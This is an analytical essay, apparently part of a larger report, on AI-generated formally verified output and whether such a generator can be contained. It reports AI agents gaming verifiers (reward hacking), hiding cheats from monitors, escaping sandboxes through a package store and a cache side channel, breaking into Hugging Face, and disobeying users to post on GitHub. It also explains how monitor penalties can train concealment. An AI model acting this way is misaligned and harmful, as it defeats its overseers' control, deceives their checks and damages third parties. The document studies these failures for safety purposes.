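Christiano's scheme and Djinnlang both make a generator's output safer by giving the generator fewer choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that restrictions strict enough to make the output safe leave users with nothing worth asking for. He presents this argument as a dialogue between Alice and Bob in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard list of axioms from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows.

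### Alice's box

Alice wants an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that it will be safe only if its builders can give it that goal and no other, which is hard. So Alice seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for its answers. Bob points out that the currents in its transistors also affect the radio waves that leave the chamber. Alice adds three layers of simulation and tells the AI nothing about its hardware. Bob says it can still manipulate the people who read its answers, and it may deduce a great deal from its own code even if nobody tells it about people.

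Alice then proposes limiting the AI's answers to a few bits, delivered at a fixed time. She would ask it which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob objects that a hostile AI could pick the policy that leads to another hostile AI, with which it can cooperate. Even a single bit can do great harm if people act on it and cannot check it.

In Alice's last version, the AI may only submit proofs in ZF of theorems that people chose beforehand. A verifier outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work, but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. Bob works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He says researchers there spend most of their effort thinking up theorems. Alice's box might have advanced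 some fields of mathematics by decades, but MIRI's field by only a week or a month.

Alice therefore lets the AI suggest theorems, for instance about a framework for building other AI systems. That would help MIRI, but Bob now fears the AI would hide a trick in it that lets the AI take over. The AI's proof could still be valid, since the danger comes from its choice of what to prove.

### The dilemma as an argument

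Bob has a demanding standard of usefulness, which Yudkowsky explains in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). Yudkowsky expects that two years after one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to do the same. He argues that the leader must therefore use its AI for a "pivotal act" powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a lethal one. To illustrate the power required, he gives the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, though he does not advocate doing so. A safe AI that is too weak for such an act would not stop the other developers.

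With that standard, the dilemma has five premises:

1. Checked output is useful only if it makes a pivotal act possible.
2. A yes-or-no verdict on a theorem that people chose cannot make a pivotal act possible.
3. If the AI contributes programs, designs or theorems that do make one possible, people cannot foresee everything that this material will do.
4. Material from a hostile AI is unsafe if people cannot foresee everything it will do.
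5. Checked output is always either a verdict on a theorem that people chose or material that the AI contributed.

It follows that checked output is either useless or unsafe. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

The fourth premise is too strong. MIRI argues that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plan, the AI is weaker than they are in that field, so no plan that people can check will save the world. But people can check a proof without understanding it, as they did with the Riemann proof. Likewise, users don't have to foresee everything a verified program does, as long as the proof rules out the harms they care about. The premise is more plausible if it covers only output whose important harms nobody can state formally, but then the dilemma depends on how much of the harm people can specify.

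The second premise is weaker than it looks, because users can build a program from a series of verdicts. A commenter on Arbital points out that Alice's box is equivalent to a good SAT solver, which decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Another comment notes that users could recover a whole solution digit by digit, much as in Christiano's scheme. They could recover a program and its proof the same way, although the AI could influence the result by declining to answer.

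The first premise matters most to people who expect danger to fall gradually, for instance as engineers remove the security holes that a hostile AI would exploit. By Yudkowsky's standard, such work only delays the danger. Whether that is right depends on how quickly other developers catch up and how lethal their systems are, rather than on proofs.

### Twenty uses for a proof oracle

Arbital recommends that anyone who proposes a restricted AI say exactly how they would use it to save the world. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, an online post, has the more modest aim of refuting the claim that mathematical provers would not help at all. It lists twenty uses related to alignment, including an encryption scheme that quantum computers cannot break, programs whose effects are limited in space and time, and a chatbot that is provably helpful, harmless and honest. One entry is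 the alignment problem itself. The post counts an AI as aligned if a simulation of all living humans, with infinite time to study the world the AI created, would agree that it is.

Commenters objected that most of the entries are not yet theorems. A theorem prover normally receives a formal statement, whereas the oracle in the post takes a question about as precise as a Mathematical Olympiad problem and formalises it. One entry is the "diamond alignment problem", which people have tried for years to specify formally without success. A commenter argued that an AI able to specify it would be more than a theorem prover. Another commenter doubted the alignment criterion because an AI might create a world that merely appeals to its judges. The author replied that such worlds arise only under intense optimisation. This offers little reassurance when the generator is powerful and hostile, because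 the generator would be optimising for exactly such a world.

The author estimated that only two or three entries would be practical with systems built before the singularity, the point at which humans lose control of AI progress. That is still enough to refute "not at all". But this oracle also chooses the formal statement and writes a readable summary of its proof, so it has much of the influence that Bob wanted to deny it.

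### The mathematics and software of 2026

Bob's example of a useless question now has an answer. AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Understanding AI reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October.

Even a one-bit answer about the Riemann hypothesis would have been worth something. Mathematicians had already proved many results that assume it is true, and a reliable "yes" would have removed that assumption from all of them. But they had long expected a yes, and most of what they still hope to gain is in the proof itself. They want to know whether it contains new ideas. Finding out requires studying what the AI wrote, which Alice's box would never have shown them.

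Software is a better counterexample to Bob, because programmers often know which theorem they want proved. In Anthropic's project on open-source libraries, for instance, the question was whether existing code could crash. When people have already written the code, a bare "yes, a proof exists" is useful, and nobody has to run anything the generator wrote. Claude wrote the specifications in that project, but people could write such specifications themselves. This checked output comes close to meeting Alice's conditions and is still valuable.

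A library that never crashes would not meet Yudkowsky's standard, because it does not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Zac Hatfield-Dodds takes a similar position in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but without requiring a pivotal act. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to develop verified software, but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. A developer who built only such tools and gave up generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. The results of 2026 therefore refute the claim that checked output has little ordinary use, but not the claim that it cannot protect the world from other AI.

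### Whether anyone can specify physical safety

The repaired fourth premise depends on how much harm people can specify, and a separate criticism is that they can specify very little. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. A proof about a drone, for example, applies to a model of the drone.

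Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail through its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

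Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Hatfield-Dodds compares asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

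A commenter complained that Dickson had attacked a straw man. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed machines that cannot make certain pathogens, which only requires a machine to compare each order with a list, as in Omohundro's biosafety example. The objection is fair, but the proof establishes only that the machine follows the list, not that the list is complete or that every permitted sequence is harmless.

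Another critic of Tegmark and Omohundro showed how hard it is to formalise even a simple concept. A specification that depends on whether a photograph contains a dog would need a mathematical function from about a million pixels to the probability that a person would see a dog. The best available function is a trained neural network, which would fill thousands of pages if written out, so using it in the specification would mean trusting the network. "This drone does no harm" is even harder to formalise, because it requires definitions of people, injury and causation that hold wherever the drone might fly.

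Omohundro answers that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems whose safety is easy to verify. He adds that physicists know the laws governing everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and rules for safe design. For a robot butler that must not leave the house, designers would model its position and the property boundary, then prove that the robot stays inside.

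The answer works well for rules about where a machine may go. But a robot butler can hurt someone without going outdoors, and a drone can hurt someone inside its permitted area. One critic also doubted that the models are exact enough for a proof. Engineers choose different approximations for different problems, rely on measurements where theory is too hard to apply, and overbuild their machines to absorb effects they cannot model. A safety margin protects against ordinary accidents, but a hostile designer can search for the conditions under which it fails.

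People can specify a good deal about the machines they design, but much less about what those machines do to everyone else. The dilemma is therefore strongest for AI-designed drugs, organisms and machines that operate in the open, and weakest for programs with narrow inputs and outputs.

### What kind of mind a strong prover would be

The sceptics also doubt that people can have a very strong theorem prover without a dangerous system behind it. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, wrote in 2021 that really good theorem proving would be only a tiny step from artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities.

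Yudkowsky was less categorical that year in a conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, about whether an AI could far surpass human mathematicians without having goals in the real world. Ngo thought it could. Yudkowsky replied that people prove theorems with some of the same abilities they use to make tools and deal with one another, so a system that learned to prove theorems might also learn to manipulate people. Similarly, he said, anything that drives red cars very well is close to being able to drive blue ones.

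But Yudkowsky also thought that a "shallow" prover might be possible, one that would memorise huge numbers of proof patterns and search very widely without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He found it plausible that a superhuman prover of formal theorems could be built without becoming an agent with its own aims. He said that if a single machine-readable proof could save the world, finding it would become the obvious line of research, but he knew of no such proof.

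A shallow prover might be fairly safe to run as a generator of verified software, but a system that understands its operators could act against them during the search, before any filter is applied to its final output. Operators cannot tell from a valid proof which kind of system found it.

Recent progress has come from general-purpose systems, not the shallow route. The Claude model behind the Riemann proof, for example, also writes prose and software. But developers had other reasons to build general models, so this doesn't show that hard proofs require general intelligence. Understanding AI raises the possibility of an AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics and coding but struggles with most other tasks, such as planning a wedding.

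Yudkowsky draws a more worrying conclusion, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including improving AI. If so, a generator good enough to write large verified programs could also help to build a more capable successor, even if it were bad at tasks that are harder to test, such as planning a wedding. A week before the Riemann proof appeared, forecasters expected one in 2035, so the generator's operators might not foresee this either.

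## Whether training against a verifier produces a system that cheats

The methods Yudkowsky has in mind are largely reinforcement learning against automatic checks, and formal proof suits them well. Lean can check millions of attempts without anyone reading them, so a model can practise on theorems that its developers cannot prove, and might surpass them this way. But the model is rewarded for whatever the checker accepts, which may include cheating.

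### How the training works

For each problem, the model writes, say, 16 attempts, with enough randomness that they differ. An attempt receives a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely and those like the rejected ones less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group. In group-normalised training, an attempt with reward r has

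advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains that subtracting the mean adjusts for difficulty. On an easy problem, most attempts pass, so the mean is high and a failure counts for more.

Suppose the theorem is false, so no valid proof exists. Normally all 16 attempts fail and get the same reward, so the model learns nothing. But if one attempt passes by exploiting a fault in the checker, the mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), or about 0.242. The exploit's advantage is (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, about +3.9, and each of the other 15 attempts has an advantage of (0 − 0.0625)/0.242, about −0.26. The update therefore reinforces only the exploit and discourages all the other attempts, even though some may have been sensible mathematics and one may have honestly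 admitted a gap.

Training reinforces an exploit less on a theorem that the model can prove, because honest proofs are rewarded too. If eight honest proofs and one exploit pass, each of the nine has an advantage of about +0.88, so the honest proofs together get eight times as much reinforcement as the exploit. Most of the reinforcement for cheating therefore comes from impossible problems, which are hard to keep out of a large training set.

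Rare faults in a verifier matter when a model makes many attempts. If the model finds a fault once in a million attempts, a test of 10,000 attempts will probably miss it. In 100 million attempts, the model should find it about 100 times, or more if each success makes the next more likely.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when cheating feeds on itself like this. They call an incorrect answer that the verifier accepts a hack, and write q for the share of hacks among accepted answers. Let G, H and N stand for correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, and let s with one of these letters be the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make that kind of answer more likely. In their simplified model of training, with a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer, q grows exactly when

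(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q, so hacks lead to more hacks. The first term measures whether the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. It can be negative, and if it is negative enough, the share of hacks shrinks even though each hack still earns the full reward. So cheating is not inevitable, and depends on whether learning to do the task properly moves the model towards the exploits or away from them.

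Moya and colleagues also proved that developers cannot tell which of these is happening from the training record alone. A hack and a correct answer both earn 1, so the record of problems, answers and rewards looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. Only an audit, meaning separate information about correctness, can distinguish the two. When they used audits of some answers to correct a language model's training, its rate of correct answers rose, whereas it had fallen without the correction.

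Formal proofs are well suited to auditing because many audits take little effort. Trainers can check each proof with a second kernel or list the axioms it depends on. They could also plant a few statements they know are false, since any accepted proof of one would expose a fault.

### Provers and coders that have cheated

DeepSeek's researchers reported in 2025 that their theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had learned to exploit a bug in one version of Lean, in which a search command could leave a gap in a proof without the usual warning. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran the model on 659 problems from a benchmark of university competition mathematics. They accepted a proof if it compiled and did not contain Lean's placeholder "sorry". When they listed the axioms behind every accepted proof, they had to reject 4 proofs from runs with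 32 attempts per problem and 8 from runs with 128. With a tree search guided by Lean's verdicts, they rejected 11 and 19. They do not attribute the higher numbers to the search. Lean's kernel had recorded the gap correctly each time, but their initial test missed it because it checked only that the proof compiled and did not contain "sorry".

Programming tasks offer more ways to cheat, because the verifier is often a set of tests running on the same computers as the model. OpenAI described several in its August 2026 technical report on an incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs. The agent found a way to write files into the environment where the original was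 stored, copied the answer into its submission and earned the reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its interface had no way to set one. It found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time directly, which also earned a reward.

OpenAI found that cheating became more common during the training runs behind the incident, although most of it was looking up answers on public websites or in version histories. The evidence on impossible tasks is consistent with the arithmetic above. The evaluation where the incident happened has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. OpenAI tries to repair broken training tasks but says it cannot easily ensure that every task has an intended solution.

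The agents also tried to hide their cheating. They tampered with their own outputs and message logs, and injected malicious code into the evaluator's environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents worked together for days to make the scorer accept their cheats. According to OpenAI, the agents wrote openly about these attempts in their reasoning and showed little sign of trying to fool human reviewers. This is roughly what one would expect from training in which graders rather than people gave the rewards.

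Other developers' models cheat as well. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, reports how often models cheated on coding problems that have no legitimate solution. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, cheated on 37.5% of them under one condition and 20.0% under another, the lowest rates of any model in the comparison.

Greater ability can reduce cheating when a task can be done honestly. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied training that rewarded models for claiming, without a certificate, that a statement was derivable, whether or not the claim was true. Models better at producing certificates bluffed less. A superhuman prover could honestly prove many more theorems, but it would have no honest way to prove a false statement.

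### How far the habit spreads

If the generator only exploited faults in Lean, better checking could fix the problem. It would be much more worrying if the same training made the generator misbehave in other ways.

In November 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported such an effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its training text. They then trained it on coding tasks, from Anthropic's real training process, where those cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

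The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and got weaker results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) used four models from two families and programming tasks that allowed three kinds of cheating. In one version, the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, but all four still learned to cheat in most runs. The worst of these models misbehaved 4.0% to 6.4% of the time, averaged over six tests of misalignment.

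In the version with invented documents, one small model's misalignment score reached 12.8%, but more than four fifths of that came from a single test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. When the researchers accidentally combined the two versions, the largest model's score fell significantly. The documents also raised two models' scores before any reinforcement learning began, an effect Anthropic had not seen. Some of the misalignment may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from rewarding it.

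The most informative experiment for a powerful generator is in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), which trained an early version of a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments known to be hackable. Qi and colleagues consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible picture of what ordinary training would produce if Anthropic did not work hard to prevent cheating. In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked a third party's infrastructure to get an answer key, even after describing that infrastructure as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on making bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

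But Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved wherever there was no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond the task at hand. They add that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly reveal a problem.

Good behaviour without a grader is little reassurance about the pipeline for verified software, because the generator there is graded throughout the search. It has a stated theorem to satisfy and gets a clear verdict, much as in the tests where Hacker-Opus attacked other computers. The experiment is an extreme case, though, because the researchers chose environments for being hackable. A developer who trained only on proofs with a strict checker would reward far fewer cheats.

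### Training against the monitors as well

Developers also use monitors, usually other AI models, to read what a model does and flag cheating. Two specialists in formal methods argued in September 2026 that this could make matters worse. They expect AI companies to train models heavily on Lean, because it checks proofs automatically, and they expect the models to learn to cheat, as models have in other training. If the companies penalise the cheating that monitors catch, what remains is cheating that deceives both Lean and the monitors. A model that has learned to do this could probably deceive many people too. The two specialists have bet on opposite sides of whether a flawed AI-written proof will fool Lean experts for at least two days.

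The penalty selects for concealment because it discourages the exploits that the monitor catches and reinforces any that it misses more strongly than training without the monitor would. Suppose that three of 16 attempts on an impossible theorem exploit the checker, and the monitor catches two of them. If the trainers set the reward of those two to 0, the third is the only success in its group, and its advantage is about +3.9. Without the monitor, each of the three exploits would have had an advantage of about +2.1.

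Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains some evidence for this from a small experimental run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheats that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of cheating are a fair measure of how often it cheated, the number of unmentioned cheats roughly quadrupled. In a similar run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before.

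This supports the middle step of the argument, that a penalty on visible cheating can teach a model to cheat quietly, but not its conclusion. The model in Google's run stopped writing certain things down, which takes much less skill than deceiving an expert who is looking for a trick. A system could also know enough logic and programming to find a fault in Lean's kernel without being good at misleading people. Skill at deceiving monitors would more plausibly carry over to deceiving people, because monitors and people read the same explanations and code.

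Developers can avoid the most direct form of this pressure. In the same report, Google says that it avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, and instead uses what they find to repair the training environments (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*). A repair removes an opportunity to cheat without teaching the model which wording the monitor dislikes. Some selection for undetected cheating remains, because cheats that the monitors miss are not repaired. Concealment can also arise without a monitor. Golechha and colleagues saw some models reason as though they were solving a problem properly and then submit a cheat. This happened more often when the training included a strong penalty for drifting from the original model.

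### Better checkers and safer training

One response is to make the checker so good that it almost never rewards cheating, and there is evidence that this helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two AI models as graders of medical and scientific answers. The weaker one agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgements and the stronger one on 92%. Training with the weaker grader raised the reward sharply while the panel's scores soon levelled off, whereas both rose together with the stronger grader. About a fifth of the answers newly rewarded by the stronger grader were still wrong, but that share did not grow.

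Sometimes one extra check is enough to stop the cheating. In training described in *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which led the AI judge to accept them by mistake. This stopped after the researchers added a check on the style of the answers.

A proof checker can be much stricter than any AI judge. Suppose that a model exploits a fault in each of two kernels once in a million attempts, and that the faults are unrelated. It would then get the same false proof past both about once in a trillion attempts, so its chance of earning a reward that way in 100 million attempts would be about 1 in 10,000. Real faults may be less independent, and a model that had already learned to exploit one kernel would only need to find a fault in the other.

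But even with a perfect kernel, training still rewards valid proofs of the wrong statement. Training needs far more problems than people can write and review by hand, so some are likely to have weak or badly translated specifications, like those that Bursuc and colleagues found. On such problems, the easiest program that satisfies the specification gets the same reward as the one people wanted. Training can thus make a generator skilled at finding gaps in specifications even if it never exploits a soundness bug, and the generator would still have that skill when users gave it their own specifications.

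A second reply is to accept that some cheating will get through and try to stop it from spreading. Qi and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting, in which the trainers' instructions say that exploiting the environment is acceptable during this exercise. The model may still learn the exploit, but using it no longer requires disobedience, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience as well. Instructions also matter after training. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the security evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in its customers' products. A company can also hold back the riskiest training, as Anthropic did, according to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*.

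These measures help developers more than they help people who want to rely on a generator they don't trust. Those people would need to confirm that the training had worked, and ordinary tests may not be enough, since Hacker-Opus looked fine in them. A generator's instructions can also change, and whenever a problem is impossible, an instruction to stay within bounds conflicts with the reward for producing a proof.

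### A prover that knows little else

The third reply is to limit what the generator knows. A prover trained only on formal mathematics might not know what a person, a company or a network is, in which case it could not manipulate its operators or break into another company's computers, whatever its training had rewarded. Yudkowsky's "shallow" prover was one version of this idea.

A narrowly specialised prover can still exploit its checker. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model specialised in Lean, found a fault in Lean. Narrowness could, however, limit how far the habit of cheating spreads to other behaviour. A model cannot frame a colleague unless it has some notion of colleagues, and it is less likely to use a known cheat that it has never read about. In the British experiment, two models cheated reliably when their instructions described the cheats, but failed to learn the cheats from documents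 alone. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary findings that documents that only discuss a model's tendency to cheat can increase or decrease its cheating. Removing such documents from the training data is therefore a plausible precaution even for a general model.

To write a secure network service, for example, a generator must understand networks, operating systems and how attackers break them, and most of that knowledge would also help it escape. A narrow prover is better suited to pure mathematics, or to a division of labour in which a trusted but weaker system writes the program and the prover only searches for the proof. Even then, the prover could look for faults in the checker instead of a valid proof.

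Developers may be able to keep a general model and remove knowledge from it when needed. In July 2026, Anthropic published research on training that confines dangerous knowledge to separate modules of a language model, which operators can switch on or off. Operators could switch off the model's knowledge of hacking or persuasion while it searches for a proof. They would need to be sure that the model could not reconstruct the missing knowledge from the remaining modules, which is harder to establish for a more capable model. Nobody has yet shown that a system with so much removed can match the general models that produced the mathematical results of 2026.

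### Cheating for reward and having lasting aims

As far as anyone can tell, Hacker-Opus is pursuing a high score on the task in front of it. The hostile generator in most of the earlier arguments has lasting aims, meaning that it pursues outcomes beyond the current task and might give up some reward now to achieve them. There is strong evidence that training against a verifier can produce a system that seeks high scores, but much less evidence that it produces lasting aims. Qi and colleagues looked for such aims and found none, though a system that had them would have reason to hide them, and the same researchers think audits already have difficulty detecting misalignment.

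Score-seeking alone can cause several of the dangers in the rest of the pipeline. A score-seeking generator that is rewarded when its proof is accepted has an incentive to deceive the checker, and to leave its computing environment if the answer or the machine that records the verdict is outside. OpenAI's agents did both without any known plan beyond their evaluation. If a score-seeker is also asked to help write the specifications it is rewarded for meeting, it will score higher when they are easy to meet.

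A score-seeker that has found a valid program gains nothing by adding deliberate harm, such as a back door. It may well deliver something careless, such as a compressor that compresses nothing, if the specification allows it. But to pick the most harmful of thousands of valid programs, a system must have a goal for what the program does once it is running. Leaking secrets through a program's running time also requires such a goal, as do most hidden messages, since a message to a future system doesn't help a generator whose only goal is the present task. An exception is messages between copies working on the same evaluation, which OpenAI's agents used to share answers.

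A system that cares only about its score on the current task would even suit Christiano's scheme, because it has no reason to accept punishment for the sake of other copies of itself. But the scheme also relied on a filter that the copies could not tamper with, and this kind of training has been found to teach systems to tamper with whatever gives out the reward.

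## Whether the generator can be contained while it searches

The filters described so far act on what the generator returns, so they cannot undo anything it did during the search. While searching, the generator runs a compiler and a proof system on its drafts. It may use libraries such as Mathlib, which programmers usually download from a package store, and operators in a hurry will run many copies of the generator at once. The compiler, the package store and the network are ordinary software and have bugs. The generator may work with them for weeks before anyone checks a proof, so containment cannot depend on the checker.

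### The escapes at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model equipped with tools. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access. The agents could install software only from a package store that OpenAI hosted, but the store could reach the internet to fetch packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used this store to escape.

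The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked files that it could not open offline, so it tried unsuccessfully to reach them by attacking the store. On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents were using the store to reach the internet.

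OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. A team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security incident did not understand their significance. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alarm on 27 June led staff to agents misusing the store, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The agents' traffic brought the store down on 4 July. OpenAI closed the holes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but a day later agents had found new holes.

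Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Over the following week, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate, and the company disclosed the incident on 21 July.

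Greenblatt studied the agents' behaviour with two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, because they assumed it would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could redact their report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read them, and these agents were often unreliable.

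One of their findings is relevant to Christiano's scheme, which fails if copies accept punishment to help each other. Some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. Many of them already expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they may have had little to lose. Still, a system trained to seek high scores did not always act only to raise its own score.

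OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so it had switched off many of its usual protections for the test, including the filters, instructions and automatic reviews that restrain the models its customers use. It also did not monitor the agents' reasoning during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

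OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the new safeguards, which include stronger sandboxes, tighter network controls and wider monitoring. The monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they watch.

On 20 September, an agent got around its network restrictions while training on an information-search task. It had to find out about a particular person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches returned nothing useful, it found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

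The agent did little harm, sending at least 20 questions, one of which asked for the capital of France. The response was more worrying. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that a person acknowledged the alarm within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training again, until 1 October. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that by then the company had also acknowledged dozens of earlier incidents, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

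### How far these cases apply to a prover

None of these agents was searching for a proof. The July agents had instructions to hack something, and they went to Hugging Face because they thought it held material about their test. A prover working on an open theorem could not find the proof on anyone's server. A prover is also easier to cut off from the internet, because it can work with copies of Lean and its libraries installed beforehand, whereas training a model to search the web requires at least an imitation of the web.

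But the agents in May and September were not working on hacking tasks. They were stuck and kept trying, and a generator that receives an unprovable theorem is stuck in the same way.

The closest case to a prover is a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. It disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that earlier models would stop when a sandbox blocked them, while this one often looked for a way around. In one test it had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its users told it to post the results only to an internal chat, but the benchmark's public instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. This task was not mathematics either, but the persistence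 that helps a model with a hard proof evidently also helps it escape a sandbox.

Skill with code can also make a generator harder to contain. GPT-6 Astra, which proved the Djinnlang translator correct, also took over a hardened simulated company network in every run it completed for the UK AI Security Institute (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Its safeguards were off, and no humans were defending the network.

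### Stronger sandboxes and physical isolation

After the September escape, OpenAI had teams of its best hacking models attack the sandboxes before it resumed training. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the results. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors, but they did find ways to break out of virtual machines and a way to communicate through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. One agent could change what the cache held, and another could detect the change by measuring how long data took to load.

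OpenAI fixed many of the flaws, but a stronger generator might find others that the attacking models could not. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, separately found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards, though neither group had checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

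Developers could use formal verification to prove that the sandbox's own software never lets a program reach the network, which would rule out many of the bugs that agents have exploited. The proof would not rule out leaks through the cache channel unless it also covered the processor's timing.

Physical isolation, or an air gap, means having no network connection. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that nuclear plants often physically disconnect important systems. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objects that AI companies would have to station research teams at data centres around the world, and doubts that the extra security would be worth the cost. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* (2026)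 reports that Anthropic also considers isolated training costly and thinks complex web research is hard to imitate offline.

These objections are weaker for a prover, which doesn't need the web. Its operators could bring in a specification, leave the machine alone for weeks, and then take out one program and one proof. If the developer also wanted to isolate training, that would account for most of the cost.

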